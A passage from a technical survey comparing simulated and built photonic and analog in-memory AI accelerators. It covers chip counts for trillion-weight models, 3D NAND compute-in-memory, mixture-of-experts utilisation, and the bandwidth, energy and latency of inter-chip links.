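Larger arrays should also help. Meyer and colleagues calculate that a 32×32 version of their processor with four wavelengths would deliver 8.2 TOPS at 1 GHz, about 150 times the present throughput. Built chips can't confirm such projections, but they give reason for caution. A 128×128 mesh of heated MZIs at 1 GHz would need about 75 mm² with the case study's component sizes. Lightmatter's 128×128 core takes up 349 mm², though it has a different layout and runs at half that speed.

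## Simulations of complete photonic systems

Most large photonic processors in the literature exist only as simulations. A system simulator starts with figures for individual components, such as the loss of a coupler or the power of a converter, and calculates the area, energy and speed of a whole machine running a particular neural network. It can include memory traffic and the time an array sits partly idle because a layer doesn't fit it, and can test designs that nobody has built. But small changes to the assumed component figures can change the results substantially.

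### The SimPhony comparison

In April 2026, Zhu and colleagues used the open-source simulator *SimPhony* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) to compare three photonic designs with NVIDIA's GPUs. SimPhony turns each neural network layer into matrix multiplications, divides them among the optical cores, and adds up the energy used by the lasers, modulators, converters and memory. It also draws a rough floor plan to account for the space needed between devices. In one example, adding up the device areas alone underestimated the layout's area by 72%.

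All three designs had eight 8×8 cores and 12 wavelengths, and used 8-bit numbers and a 5 GHz clock. One was a mesh of MZIs, another was a bank of microrings, and the third was a time-multiplexed crossbar from *Lightening-Transformer* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2023). As in *TeMPO*, the crossbar's fast modulators encode both matrices again every cycle. Each crossbar core multiplies an 8×12 matrix by a 12×8 matrix per cycle, so the eight cores peak at about 61 TOPS, 1/32 of an H100's peak.

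The test workloads were a linear layer, which multiplies four input vectors by a fixed 512×1,024 matrix, and an attention step of the same size. Each takes 2.1 million MACs, which the crossbar could finish in about 70 nanoseconds at full speed.

The crossbar came close to NVIDIA's A100 on density and efficiency and beat the newer B200 on efficiency. However, the A100 delivers only about 0.76 TOPS/mm², less than a third of the H100's density. The mesh and the ring bank did worse than the crossbar, mainly because of converters, data movement and control. Zhu and colleagues show these results as charts, so the rankings are clearer than the exact values.

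The simulator and the winning design have overlapping authors, and Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present both as their own group's work in *Toward Large-Scale Photonics-Empowered AI Systems*. This overlap doesn't make the ranking wrong, but nobody has checked it against hardware. The SimPhony team validated the tool against earlier simulations of *TeMPO* and Lightening-Transformer because no measurements of multi-core photonic systems were available. A group at NYU Abu Dhabi has since explored variants of the crossbar in *DxPTA* (Putra, Serunjogi and colleagues, 2026), but it used the Lightening-Transformer simulator, so this isn't an independent check.

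The advantage over the B200 is also hard to reconcile with the crossbar's original paper, *Lightening-Transformer*, which gives a total power of 96 W at 8 bits for a version with sixteen 12×12 cores. That version's peak would be 276 TOPS, or 2.9 TOPS/W, about the same as an H100 and well below the B200's 4.5. Larger cores should be more efficient than 8×8 ones, so the 2026 comparison is presumably based on better converters or modulators.

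### Attention and fixed-weight optics

A language model uses attention to relate each token (a word or part of a word) to the others. It computes a query, key and value for every token, then multiplies the matrix of queries by the matrix of keys. Both matrices change with the text, whereas a linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights that stay fixed after training.

This is a serious problem for a mesh of MZIs, which needs new phase settings for every new matrix. According to *Lightening-Transformer*, calculating the settings for a 12×12 matrix takes about 1.5 milliseconds on a CPU, or 7.5 million cycles at 5 GHz. The key matrix in the SimPhony test would split into about 3,700 blocks of that size. Calculating their settings would take 5.5 seconds, while the crossbar does the multiplication in 70 nanoseconds.

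Demirkiran and colleagues point out that finding the settings has the same computational complexity as a matrix multiplication, so although a dedicated digital circuit could find them faster than a CPU, it might as well do the multiplication itself. The phase shifters also need time to move, and the mechanical ones in *Lightening-Transformer* take 2 microseconds, or 10,000 cycles.

The mesh could keep the keys of earlier tokens if it served only one user and one layer, because those keys don't change while a model writes its answer. A server that handles many conversations has a different set of keys for each conversation in every layer, so it would have to reload the mesh constantly.

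Ring banks can change their weights faster, but they encode numbers as brightness, which can't be negative, so the controller has to split signed matrices into positive and negative parts and multiply the parts separately. This takes two to four times as much work or hardware. In one simulated attention step, holding the rings at their settings took more than 40% of the energy.

Slow optics can still do the linear layers while digital circuits handle attention. In *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode*, Bagchi, Pietrak and colleagues (2026) simulate such a system, called OptiDecode. Some of these researchers work at the free-space optics startup Lumai. A model normally stores the keys and values of all previous tokens and reads them back for each new one. OptiDecode instead stores each layer's inputs, which take half the memory, and recomputes the keys and values from them using optical tiles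 that hold fixed weights.

For OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, a recent NVIDIA GPU could fetch one token's stored inputs in 1.54 nanoseconds but would need 121 nanoseconds to recompute the keys and values. When optics recomputed them instead, attention ran 1.92 to 1.99 times as fast as on an ideal GPU with the same memory bandwidth, compared with a theoretical maximum of 2.

Recomputing keys and values at that rate requires about 390,000 TOPS, as much as 200 H100s provide, and at best doubles the speed of one step. The full design has 72 tiles with 2,048 ADCs each. At the density of imec's 16 nm ADC, the ADCs alone would cover about 2,000 mm², more than the area of two H100 dies. The 2,048×2,048 tile is a design target rather than a product. The method also suits only models in which every attention head has its own keys and values. Many newer models share them between heads,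 so their stored keys and values already take up less memory than the inputs would.

### Core size, wavelengths, precision and clock rate

Zhu and colleagues also varied the settings of a single core running the linear layer. Larger cores and more wavelengths generally improved efficiency. Faster clocks helped less and less, because the drivers and readout circuits used more power as they sped up. Higher precision sharply reduced efficiency. Throughout, DACs and modulators used more energy than lasers or data movement.

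Larger cores help because they use each converted number more often, as in the homodyne grid. Extra wavelengths don't increase this reuse, but they let one detector reading cover more products.

*Lightening-Transformer* estimates that enlarging a single 4-bit core from 8 to 32 rows, columns and wavelengths would raise its area from 5.9 to 49.3 mm² and its power from 1.1 to 17 W, while its peak throughput would rise from 5 to 328 TOPS. Density would therefore increase from 0.87 to 6.6 TOPS/mm², and efficiency from 4.7 to 19 TOPS/W. The estimate for the largest core looks doubtful, because the link budgets in Brunner and colleagues' roadmap allow only two to three bits for 32×32 arrays, although those budgets are for different layouts.

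Raising the precision from 4 to 8 bits increases the power of the sixteen-core version from 28 to 96 W. DACs consume more than half of the 96 W.

### ADEPT

In 2021, Demirkiran and colleagues studied how much of an optical core's advantage remains in a complete computer. Their design, ADEPT, combines a 128×128 mesh of MZIs at 10 GHz with 22 nm digital electronics and 400 MB of on-chip memory. They compared it with a digital system of ten systolic arrays, which are grids of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours. Each array ran at 1 GHz, so that together the ten matched the optical clock rate. The digital system also used a 22 nm process and had the same amount of memory.

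| Network | Advantage in throughput per watt, matrix multiplication only (best case) | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 9.87 times | 4.89 times |
| BERT-large (language) | 9.32 times | 3.24 times |
| RNN-T (speech) | 7.69 times | 9.06 times |
| Average | 8.96 times | 5.73 times |

Including the rest of the system cut the advantage by half or more for two of the three networks. RNN-T was the exception, probably because the full-system test used smaller batches, which suit the mesh better than the systolic array. Optical devices used 10 to 35% of ADEPT's power. Most of the remaining power went to converters, memory and the links between the optical and electronic chips.

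The operations between matrix multiplications are few, but they also affect the running time. When the digital circuits performed them at the same time as the mesh multiplied matrices, the running time fell by up to 43% for BERT-large and 48% for RNN-T.

The average of 5.73 is relative to a 22 nm digital design, not a GPU, and it depends heavily on the optical loss in the MZIs. Demirkiran and colleagues assume a loss of 0.04 dB per MZI, or about 10 dB for the 257 MZIs in the light's path. At 0.1 dB per MZI, the laser would need 35 times as much power. ADEPT draws 22.5 W on ResNet-50, and the optics use at least a tenth of that. If nearly all of that tenth goes to the laser, the higher loss would raise the total to about 98 W, close to the digital system's 110 W.

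They also assume that new weights load in 10 nanoseconds. This fits Lightmatter's claims for its mechanical phase shifters, but not the 2 microseconds given in *Lightening-Transformer*. If 3,000 input vectors take 300 nanoseconds to pass through the mesh between weight changes, the mesh would be busy 97% of the time with the faster devices and 13% with the slower ones.

ADEPT saves power but not area. Memory takes up 86% of its 706 mm², and its peak throughput is 328 TOPS, or 0.46 TOPS/mm². The optics and their converters cover about 92 mm², whereas the digital arrays with the same peak throughput cover about 70 mm².

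### Memory and idle hardware

In *Architecture-Level Modeling of Photonic Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, Andrulis, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024) modeled Albireo, another group's photonic accelerator design, in their own simulator. Their energy figures matched the published ones to within 0.4% on average. Their simulated throughput for the image classifier AlexNet was far lower than the published figure, because some of AlexNet's layers have shapes that leave most of Albireo's optical units idle.

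The original study also left out the energy used by external memory. Under optimistic assumptions about future optics, external memory accounted for 75% of total energy, so even optics that used no energy could save at most another 25%. Processing inputs in batches and keeping intermediate results on the chip cut total energy by two thirds. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence on batch size in an analysis of transformers on optical hardware, which saved energy mainly with large models and large batches.

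In *LightCode*, Tomich, Zhong and Englund (2025) simulated the language model Llama-7B processing a prompt on a GPU and a photonic unit together. Moving the linear operations to the photonic unit saved up to 50% of the energy but didn't make the model faster. They attribute the lack of speedup to memory, which can't supply data quickly enough to keep photonic units busy. The simulation leaves out noise, drift and calibration, so the real energy saving would probably be smaller.

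SimPhony avoids this bottleneck by giving the chip enough on-chip memory bandwidth to keep the cores supplied. The test layer has only half a million weights, which easily fit on a chip. If the crossbar had to stream a large model's weights from external memory for four inputs at a time, it would need 7.7 terabytes per second to stay busy. That is more than twice the memory bandwidth of an H100, which has 32 times the chip's throughput. A GPU would also stall with so few inputs, but the GPU figures in such comparisons are usually peak ratings.

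### Simulated and built densities

The smaller version of Lightening-Transformer, with eight 12×12 cores, peaks at 138 TOPS on 60.3 mm², including converters, lasers and on-chip memory. Its density of 2.3 TOPS/mm² almost equals the H100's 2.4. However, this figure assumes 14 and 16 nm processes for the electronics and about 1,440 modulators measuring only 260 × 20 µm each. The table shows how the density changes with larger parts.

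| Assumption | Area | Density |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 60 mm² | 2.3 TOPS/mm² |
| Memory and DACs twice as large, roughly as at 28 nm | 90 mm² | 1.5 TOPS/mm² |
| Modulators ten times as large | 128 mm² | 1.1 TOPS/mm² |
| Standard foundry electro-optic modulators | 1,110 mm² | 0.12 TOPS/mm² |

The last row is too pessimistic, since custom modulators can be much smaller than a foundry's standard ones. Some of the design's assumptions are also conservative. Its 5 GHz clock is slow for modern modulators, and its wavelength filters could in principle separate 112 wavelengths instead of 12.

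Lightening-Transformer's simulated density is about 50 times the 0.047 TOPS/mm² of Lightmatter's processor, and ADEPT's is about 10 times that figure, which excludes Lightmatter's control chips. ADEPT is the closer comparison, because several of its designers worked at Lightmatter and both designs use 128×128 arrays. ADEPT's clock is 20 times as fast as Lightmatter's, and its optics take up about 49 mm², while each of Lightmatter's finished cores takes up 349 mm², including mixed-signal circuits. At roughly 8 billion operations per image, ADEPT's simulated performance on ResNet-50 works out to about 13 TOPS/W, 15 times the efficiency of Lightmatter's processor.

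## Chips needed to hold a frontier model's weights

Lightmatter's optical cores each hold 16,384 weights at a time, as does ADEPT's mesh. The largest language models have a trillion weights or more. A design that keeps every weight in its array therefore needs a minimum number of chips to hold the model, however fast they are.

In a crossbar, the cell that stores a weight also does the multiplication. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs at least a trillion cells, and usually two trillion, because signed weights take two cells each. A GPU's multipliers are separate from its memory, so it can fetch weights in turn and use the same multipliers for a model of any size. Doubling a crossbar's clock rate doubles its throughput but doesn't reduce the number of cells it needs.

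### Model sizes in 2026

Developers publish the sizes of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights for the Chinese model, which was released in July 2026. Moonshot released the weights of its successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that K3.1 Pro is the same size and takes up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per weight. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, gives 975 billion weights for Inkling, a model from the US company Thinking Machines Lab. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion weights.

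| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |

The share is small because these are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of them (16 of 896 in Kimi K3).

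Closed labs generally don't publish the sizes of their models, so figures for them are estimates. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimates that the original GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion weights. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) takes one trillion weights as the size of a current frontier model, which is a convenient unit for the chip counts below. Kimi K3 needs 2.8 times as many chips.

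### A trillion weights on four technologies

| Technology | Weights per unit | Units needed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter optical core | 16,384 | 61 million cores | 21,300 m² |
| IBM 64-core phase-change chip | 4.2 million | 240,000 chips | 34 m² |
| Mythic M1076 flash chip | 80 million | 12,500 chips | 2.4 m² |
| 3D NAND flash | 25 million per 5 mm² | 40,000 blocks | 0.20 m² |

The optical cores would cover about three football pitches, or 260 times the area of all the GPU dies in the reference cluster. At four cores to a package and 78 W per package, they would draw 1.2 gigawatts. Lightmatter counts roughly a million photonic components in each package, about 15 per weight, and needed dedicated circuits to stabilise every one. Even with the 512×512 array that Lightmatter's team hopes to fit on one die, the model would need 3.8 million dies. Neurophos's planned million-cell arrays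 would do far better, but the model would still need a million of them, and their optical cells alone would cover 25 m².

The area for IBM's chips is the full 144 mm² of each chip, including the parts that don't multiply. Narayanan and colleagues also list a 16 nm digital macro that computes in SRAM. It holds about 140,000 weights per square millimetre, nearly five times the density of IBM's chip, but SRAM loses its contents without power, and the macro's stated efficiency excludes the energy used to reload weights.

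The 40 nm M1076 is the most relevant chip to a country limited to mature nodes. Its 76 arrays hold 79.7 million weights, so holding a trillion weights would take about 12,500 chips, which together would draw only about 40 kW. But seven H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, can hold the same trillion weights at 4 bits. The M1076 chips would have about as much peak computing power as 105 H100s, but their owner would have to buy all 12,500 to run even one copy of the model.

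### Reloading weights into optical cores

An optical accelerator has to work through a large model in blocks, since nobody is likely to build 61 million cores. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes how to do this with a 16×16 core. The controller divides an M×K matrix into MK/256 blocks. It loads one block, streams all N input vectors through it, then loads the next. A 4,096×4,096 matrix takes 65,536 loads however many input vectors there are, so the number of loads per vector falls as N grows.

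A trillion weights would fill a 128×128 core 61 million times. If the weights are set by heaters that take 1 to 10 microseconds to settle, a machine with 1,000 such cores would spend 0.06 to 0.6 seconds of every pass through the model waiting for them. At Lightmatter's clock rate of 500 MHz, a 10-microsecond wait lasts 5,000 cycles. With that wait, each core would need 45,000 input vectors per block of weights to stay busy 90% of the time.

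Training can supply batches that large, and so can a server processing many long prompts together. Such batches are harder to fill during answer generation, because each conversation adds only one token at a time. Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches because each expert receives only some of the tokens. In Kimi K3, an expert receives one token in 56 on average, so giving each expert 45,000 tokens would take a batch of about 2.5 million tokens.

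Faster weight cells would help. *A Mixed-Signal Photonic SRAM-based High-Speed Energy-Efficient Photonic Tensor Core* (2025) simulates an optical memory cell on a 45 nm process that can change its value at 20 GHz, using 0.5 pJ each time. Writing a trillion 4-bit weights would then take at most 2 joules. An H100 at peak uses about 0.7 joules for one token's two trillion operations, so the writing energy per token would be small by comparison once a few dozen tokens shared each load. But the weights would still have to come from a separate memory, which loses the main advantage of storing them in the array.

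### The 3D NAND design

*4K-memristor analog-grade passive crossbar circuit* pointed out in 2021 that planar memory, which has a single flat layer of cells, could hardly hold very large models on a chip, such as mixture-of-experts networks with up to 137 billion weights. Narayanan's team at IBM and Micron solved this in November 2026 with 3D NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, which stacks many layers of cells (tiers) on the same area of silicon.

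The team built the memory and the electronics separately and joined them by hybrid bonding. Both surfaces have matching grids of copper pads, each pad a few micrometres wide, that connect directly when the surfaces meet. In a multiplication, 1,024 bonds carry the inputs to the rows of one tier in each of the memory's four arrays, and another 2,048 carry the column currents to the ADCs on a 14 nm logic die.

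Each weight takes four cells, where two rows cross two columns. One row carries positive inputs and the other negative ones, and subtracting one column's current from the other's gives the result its sign. Two of the four cells hold the weight, and the other two stay at the lowest conductance. One tier of an array therefore holds 512×256 weights, and four 48-tier arrays hold 25.2 million. If the inputs are never negative, as in many image networks, one row per weight is enough and the capacity doubles.

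To program the chip, a controller erases a block of memory and then sets each cell in turn to one of 16 conductance levels. The chip disconnects the logic die during programming because flash needs high voltages that could damage that die.

The chip sends each 8-bit input in several slices, and a multiplication takes 360 nanoseconds. At the end of a slice, a partly filled capacitor in the oscillator-based ADCs would normally lose its charge and cause an error. Carrying that charge over to the next slice made the results noticeably more accurate. At 360 nanoseconds, the errors were about as large as those of a digital calculation with 3-bit weights. Running the chip more slowly reduced the errors, though not quite to the 4-bit level.

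The chip reaches 2.92 TOPS and 4.2 TOPS/W, which is 1.5 times the H100's efficiency. Narayanan and colleagues measured the power while the chip repeated a few multiplications, so the efficiency figure doesn't account for most of the work a complete accelerator does between multiplications. They also ran an image classifier with 11 million weights, doing the matrix multiplications on the chip and everything else in software. It classified 95.96% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 96.39% for an all-software version. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, a harder test with 100 categories, where it scored 76.57% compared with 79.8%.

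These are measurements, but the storage density is partly an estimate. It is calculated by dividing 25.2 million weights by 5 mm², the estimated area of the circuits that the design needs. The test chip is considerably larger because the team reused existing circuits and contact pads. The result is about 5.0 million weights per square millimetre. The headline figure is 4.8 million because it is given in units of 1,048,576. At the corrected density, a trillion weights take 0.20 m², compared with 0.21 m² if 4.8 million is taken literally. The memory and the logic are on separate pieces of silicon, so if both have the same area, the total is about 0.4 m².

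Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of five, the 3D NAND design is by far the most compact way to hold a large model in an analog array. Its density could still improve, since *Physical Foundation Models* assumes 30 gigabits per square millimetre for plain memory, about 1,500 times the density of the 3D NAND design at 4 bits per weight. However, the design's compute density is only 0.58 TOPS/mm², a quarter of the H100's.

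Making the chip requires a 3D NAND production line, a 14 nm logic line and equipment to bond the two. The prototype used individual logic dies bonded to a memory wafer. For production, the team favours bonding whole wafers, a mature technique with good yields, but the dies on both wafers would have to be the same size. A 28 nm logic die might take twice the area of a 14 nm one, since converter area grows roughly in proportion to the node. A trillion weights would then need about 0.4 m² of logic, so the older node would still be acceptable for storage.

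### What the chip counts leave out

The counts include the extra cells for signed weights, but assume that each weight needs only one bit slice. This is more plausible for Kimi K3, because Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights. An 8-bit model would need at least two bit slices per weight, which would at least double the number of chips. Cells with more levels would reduce the number. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (Trejo Pizzo, 2025) proposes hafnium-oxide cells with hundreds of levels, but the design is theoretical. According to its noise analysis, neighbouring levels have to be about six standard deviations apart to keep errors near one in a billion.

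Matrices also rarely fill arrays exactly. *Scaling Up Analog CIM* (Ren, Zhao and Yang, 2026) simulates language models on resistive-memory dies that each hold 8.4 million 4-bit weights. OPT-6.7B fills 768 dies exactly. The linear layers of OPT-13B have 12.6 billion weights, enough to fill 1,500 dies, but the layout uses 2,200, presumably because the matrices divide less evenly across the arrays. Another layout, which sends less data between dies, uses 2,400. With similar overhead, a trillion weights would need 18,000 to 20,000 M1076 chips instead of 12,500.

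Some cells will be faulty, so each array needs spare rows or columns. The stored values also drift as phase-change cells become less conductive and flash cells leak charge, so a controller has to rewrite them occasionally. A chip can't process requests during a rewrite, so a service that never stops would need spare chips.

The attention cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens, needs separate hardware because it grows with every token. Cells made for stable weights are usually too slow to write or wear out too quickly. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes gain cells, which store charge and are easy to rewrite. Ren and colleagues use digital circuits with 2 GB of memory, which holds about 2,400 tokens for OPT-13B at 16 bits. Kimi K3 accepts a million tokens.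 Its attention layers work differently, but a server with many users would still need a great deal of conventional memory.

### Idle experts

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *ROMER* that when a mixture-of-experts model runs on analog arrays, an expert that no token is routed to can stay in its array without using energy, whereas a GPU short of memory has to keep swapping experts in and out. But the idle expert still takes up area, and its multipliers sit idle with it. On a GPU, an idle expert occupies only cheap memory, and the multipliers work on other experts.

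Suppose an accelerator stores one copy of Kimi K3's weights. Some weights, such as those in the attention layers, are used for every token, so the arrays that hold them limit how many tokens per second the machine can process. Even when those arrays are always busy, the whole machine does only 104 billion MACs in the time it could do 2.8 trillion, so its delivered compute density is at most 3.7% of its peak. For the M1076, density falls from 0.087 to 0.003 TOPS/mm², about 750 times below the H100's peak. GPUs also fall short of their peak, but rarely by this much when they process large batches.

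Designers can recover most of the loss by copying the busy weights. If S is the number of weights that every token uses and E the number in the experts, then S + E is 2,800 billion and S + E/56 is 104 billion. This makes S only about 55 billion, so extra copies are cheap:

| Copies of the always-used weights | Weights stored | Largest share of arrays busy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 trillion | 3.7% |
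| 10 | 3.3 trillion | 32% |
| 56 | 5.8 trillion | 100% |

The calculation assumes many simultaneous requests and an even spread of tokens among the experts. Analog noise can make that spread uneven. Zhou and colleagues simulated the effect using noise measured on a real chip, and found that the router sent too many tokens to a few experts and left most of the others nearly unused. DeepSeek-MoE answered 47.1% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without noise, 41.5% with the noise expected at 25 °C, and 36.8% at 80 °C.

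Their remedy overwrites the least-used experts with copies of the busiest ones. Averaging two noisy copies halves the variance of the noise, and a second adjustment makes the router less overconfident. Together, these changes brought the score back to 45.0% at 25 °C and 43.2% at 80 °C, and increased power use by an average of about 7% across four models. But rarely used experts still matter. Overwriting 16 experts per layer instead of four or six made another model much worse at predicting text than it had been with no replacement.

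Low activity also makes standby power important. Ren and colleagues, whose work the analog chip company TetraMem partly funds, calculate that running OPT-13B on analog hardware would take 59 joules for 64 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, compared with a published figure of 5,474 joules on an A100. The A100 served one request at a time, which is very inefficient for a GPU, and the analog figure excludes the power that dies draw while idle. If each of the 2,200 dies drew 10 milliwatts on standby, together they would use another 220 joules every ten seconds.

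The 3D NAND design wastes less area on idle experts than flat arrays do, because all 48 tiers share one set of ADCs and only one tier works at a time. If one tier in each stack held weights that every token uses and the other 47 held experts, a token would need about 1.8 readings from each stack on average. The electronics, which determine the chip's area, could then stay in use without extra copies. *NASiC* (2026) also proposes 3D NAND for mixture-of-experts models, but for personal devices. *Area-Efficient In-Memory Computing for Mixture-of-Experts via Multiplexing and Caching* (2026) addresses the same waste of area.

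*Physical Foundation Models* goes further and proposes building the weights permanently into the hardware, since giving up reprogramming could make storage denser and more efficient. But the hardware could become outdated very quickly. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro after about three months, and further training changed the values of the weights, though not their number.

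## Traffic between many low-density chips

When a model is spread over thousands of chips, data has to move between them for every token. The amount depends on where engineers split the model. Smaller chips require more splits, so they send more data per operation.

### Splitting by layer, by matrix and by batch

Pipeline parallelism splits a model by layer, giving each chip a run of consecutive layers. For each token, a chip sends its output activations, a list of numbers as long as the model's hidden width, to the chip that holds the next layers.

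Splitting by matrix, or tensor parallelism, divides each weight matrix among several chips. For the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4) and the input (5, 6), a chip with the first column computes 10 and 15, and a chip with the second computes 6 and 24. The chips then have to add their results to get 16 and 39. They usually do this with an all-reduce, which sums the vectors from all the chips and gives every chip the total. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues, 2025) counts two all-reduces per layer.

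Data parallelism splits the batch across groups of chips, each holding a full copy of the model. The groups don't communicate with each other during inference, but each needs enough chips to store every weight, or about 12,500 M1076s for a trillion weights.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model can also be on different chips. Every layer then has to send each token's activations to the chosen experts, as Madhavan, Carson and colleagues (2026) note in a Lightmatter talk, *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects*.

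### Bytes per token

With p chips in a pipeline, a hidden width of h and b bytes per number, a token crosses p − 1 boundaries:

pipeline traffic per token = (p − 1) × h × b

Xu and colleagues' formula is twice as large because it counts two tensors at each boundary.

For a matrix split over t chips, a common method arranges the chips in a ring and cuts the vector into t pieces. In each step, every chip sends one piece of h × b ÷ t bytes to its neighbour. Adding up the pieces takes t − 1 steps, and distributing the totals takes another t − 1:

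traffic per chip for one matrix = 2 × (t − 1) ÷ t × h × b

The table applies both formulas to a hidden width of 16,384 with 16-bit numbers, so one vector takes 32.8 kilobytes (KB). This width is larger than the 4,096 to 7,168 that Madhavan and colleagues give for current mixture-of-experts models.

| Sent per token | 100 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Layer split, per chip | 32.8 KB | 32.8 KB |
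| Layer split, total | 3.2 MB | 328 MB |
| One matrix, per chip | 64.9 KB | 65.5 KB |
| One matrix, total | 6.5 MB | 655 MB |

Each chip sends about the same amount of data in both columns, but with 10,000 chips, each does only a hundredth as much work as it would with 100. Multiplying by a 16,384×16,384 matrix takes 537 million operations per token. Each chip would perform 83 operations per byte sent if the work were split across 100 chips, but only 0.8 if it were split across 10,000.

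Neither 10,000-chip split is realistic on its own. Splitting the matrix by columns would leave each chip with fewer than two of the 16,384 columns, and splitting the model by layers is limited because few models have more than about a hundred. A more plausible arrangement combines the two, with 100 pipeline stages of 100 chips each. If the model has 100 layers with 12 × 16,384² weights each, or 322 billion in total, each chip performs 64 million operations per token and sends about 162 KB. The two all-reduces account for 130 KB of this, and the rest goes to the next stage. Each chip therefore performs about 400 operations per byte sent.

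If 100 GPUs held one layer each, each GPU would perform about 200,000 operations per byte sent. At peak compute throughput, an H100 would send 10 GB/s. An M1076 would send 42 GB/s, although it has less than 1% of the H100's compute throughput.

Square tiles reduce the problem but don't remove it. A chip that holds a tile of a×a weights performs a/2 MACs for each number it takes in or sends out, so a chip with a quarter as many weights needs twice as much traffic per operation. IBM's 64-core chip holds the equivalent of a 2,048×2,048 tile, which gives 1,024 MACs per number. The M1076 performs about 4,500.

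### Energy per bit

*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) compares the energy of complete links, including the circuits that drive them. Co-packaged optics (CPO) put the optical parts in the same package as the processor. VCSELs are small lasers that emit light from the surface of a chip.

| Link | Energy per bit | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Passive copper cable | 5 pJ | about 1 m |
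| Pluggable optical module | 13.5 pJ | 10 m and beyond |
| Co-packaged optics with microrings | about 8 pJ | several km |
| Co-packaged optics with VCSELs | about 2 pJ (estimated) | about 150 m |

Kohli and Teissier favour VCSELs, and they expect slower, wider VCSEL arrays to reach 0.75 pJ.

The arrangement with 100 stages of 100 chips sends about 1.6 GB per token. Sending this data would take 65 millijoules over copper, 175 over pluggable optics, or 26 over VCSEL links at 2 pJ per bit. The arithmetic would take 124 millijoules at the M1076's efficiency, so pluggable optics would use more energy than the computation. For the 100-GPU pipeline, link energy is negligible, at about 0.13 millijoules over copper.

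### Link latency

*Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues, 2026) reports a round trip of 1.61 microseconds between two NVIDIA B300 GPUs, or about 0.8 microseconds each way. At 0.8 microseconds per link, the links would delay each token by 80 microseconds in a 100-stage pipeline and 8 milliseconds in a 10,000-stage one. The longer pipeline would also need 10,000 tokens in progress at once to keep every stage busy.

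Matrix splits are more sensitive to latency because the chips can't continue until each all-reduce finishes. A ring of 10,000 chips needs 19,998 steps per all-reduce. At half a microsecond per step, that would take 10 milliseconds, and the 200 all-reduces needed for a 100-layer model would take 2 seconds per token. Other patterns need far fewer steps. Exchanging data with partners at doubling distances takes 14, although the simplest version sends the whole vector at every step.

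Thürmer and colleagues simulated an all-reduce across 512 accelerators. The operation took about 5.2 microseconds through electronic switches and 3.2 through optical ones, which direct light without converting it to electrical signals. With 200 all-reduces per token, these times would limit one user to about 960 tokens per second with electronic switches and 1,560 with optical ones, however fast the arithmetic was. In their simulation of a complete model with 5 trillion weights, optical switching raised the speed for one user from 458 to 698 tokens per second. Most of the team works at Salience Labs, which develops optical switches.

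Better software can't reduce these delays much further. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and Chen, 2026) reports GPU communication routines whose latency is within 7% of the hardware's lower limit.

### Package edge

Most links leave a chip through its edge, so doubling a chip's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles the room for links. UCIe 2.0, a standard for links between chips in one package, provides 28 to 224 GB/s per millimetre of edge with standard packaging and 165 to 1,317 GB/s with advanced packaging (Das Sharma, *Updates on UCIe Technology*, 2024). UCIe 3.0 raises bandwidth per millimetre by a factor of 1.7 to 2, according to Das Sharma's *UCIe 3.0 Specification*. Co-packaged optics reach roughly 125 GB/s per millimetre (*Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, 2025) and work over much longer distances.

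Low compute density makes this limit easier to meet. The M1076 has about 55 mm of edge if it is square, and its 42 GB/s would need less than 1 mm of it. The link hardware is a bigger problem. Pluggable modules carrying 42 GB/s would take up about 250 mm², more than the chip itself, at the density *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* gives for them. Co-packaged optics would need only 10 to 14 mm².

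A very dense optical core would have the opposite problem, too little edge for its data. Neurophos's planned array would take in and send out a combined 56 terabytes per second with 4-bit numbers. The 25 mm² array has only 20 mm of edge, enough for about 26 terabytes per second even at UCIe 2.0's top speed. Most of the data would have to stay in memory stacked on the core or placed around it in the same chip.

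### Mapping studies

Isobar, a November 2026 framework from Ren and colleagues, simulates language models on grids of 768 to 2,200 analog dies. Each die exchanges data with its neighbours over 0.4 GB/s links, the speed of the on-chip links in IBM's 64-core chip. Isobar searches for a placement of the weights that avoids concentrating traffic on a few links. For Gemma-7B on 1,232 dies, Ren and colleagues report that the search cut communication time by 23.3% and total latency by 18.6% compared with the best alternative.

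How the matrices were divided mattered more than placement. Splitting OPT-13B's query, key and value weight matrices by row left partial sums that had to cross the grid, totaling 6.3 GB for a 512-token prompt. Splitting them by column produced finished outputs and reduced this traffic to 0.3 GB. The column split required 2,400 dies instead of 2,200, but latency fell from 11.2 to 4.1 seconds.

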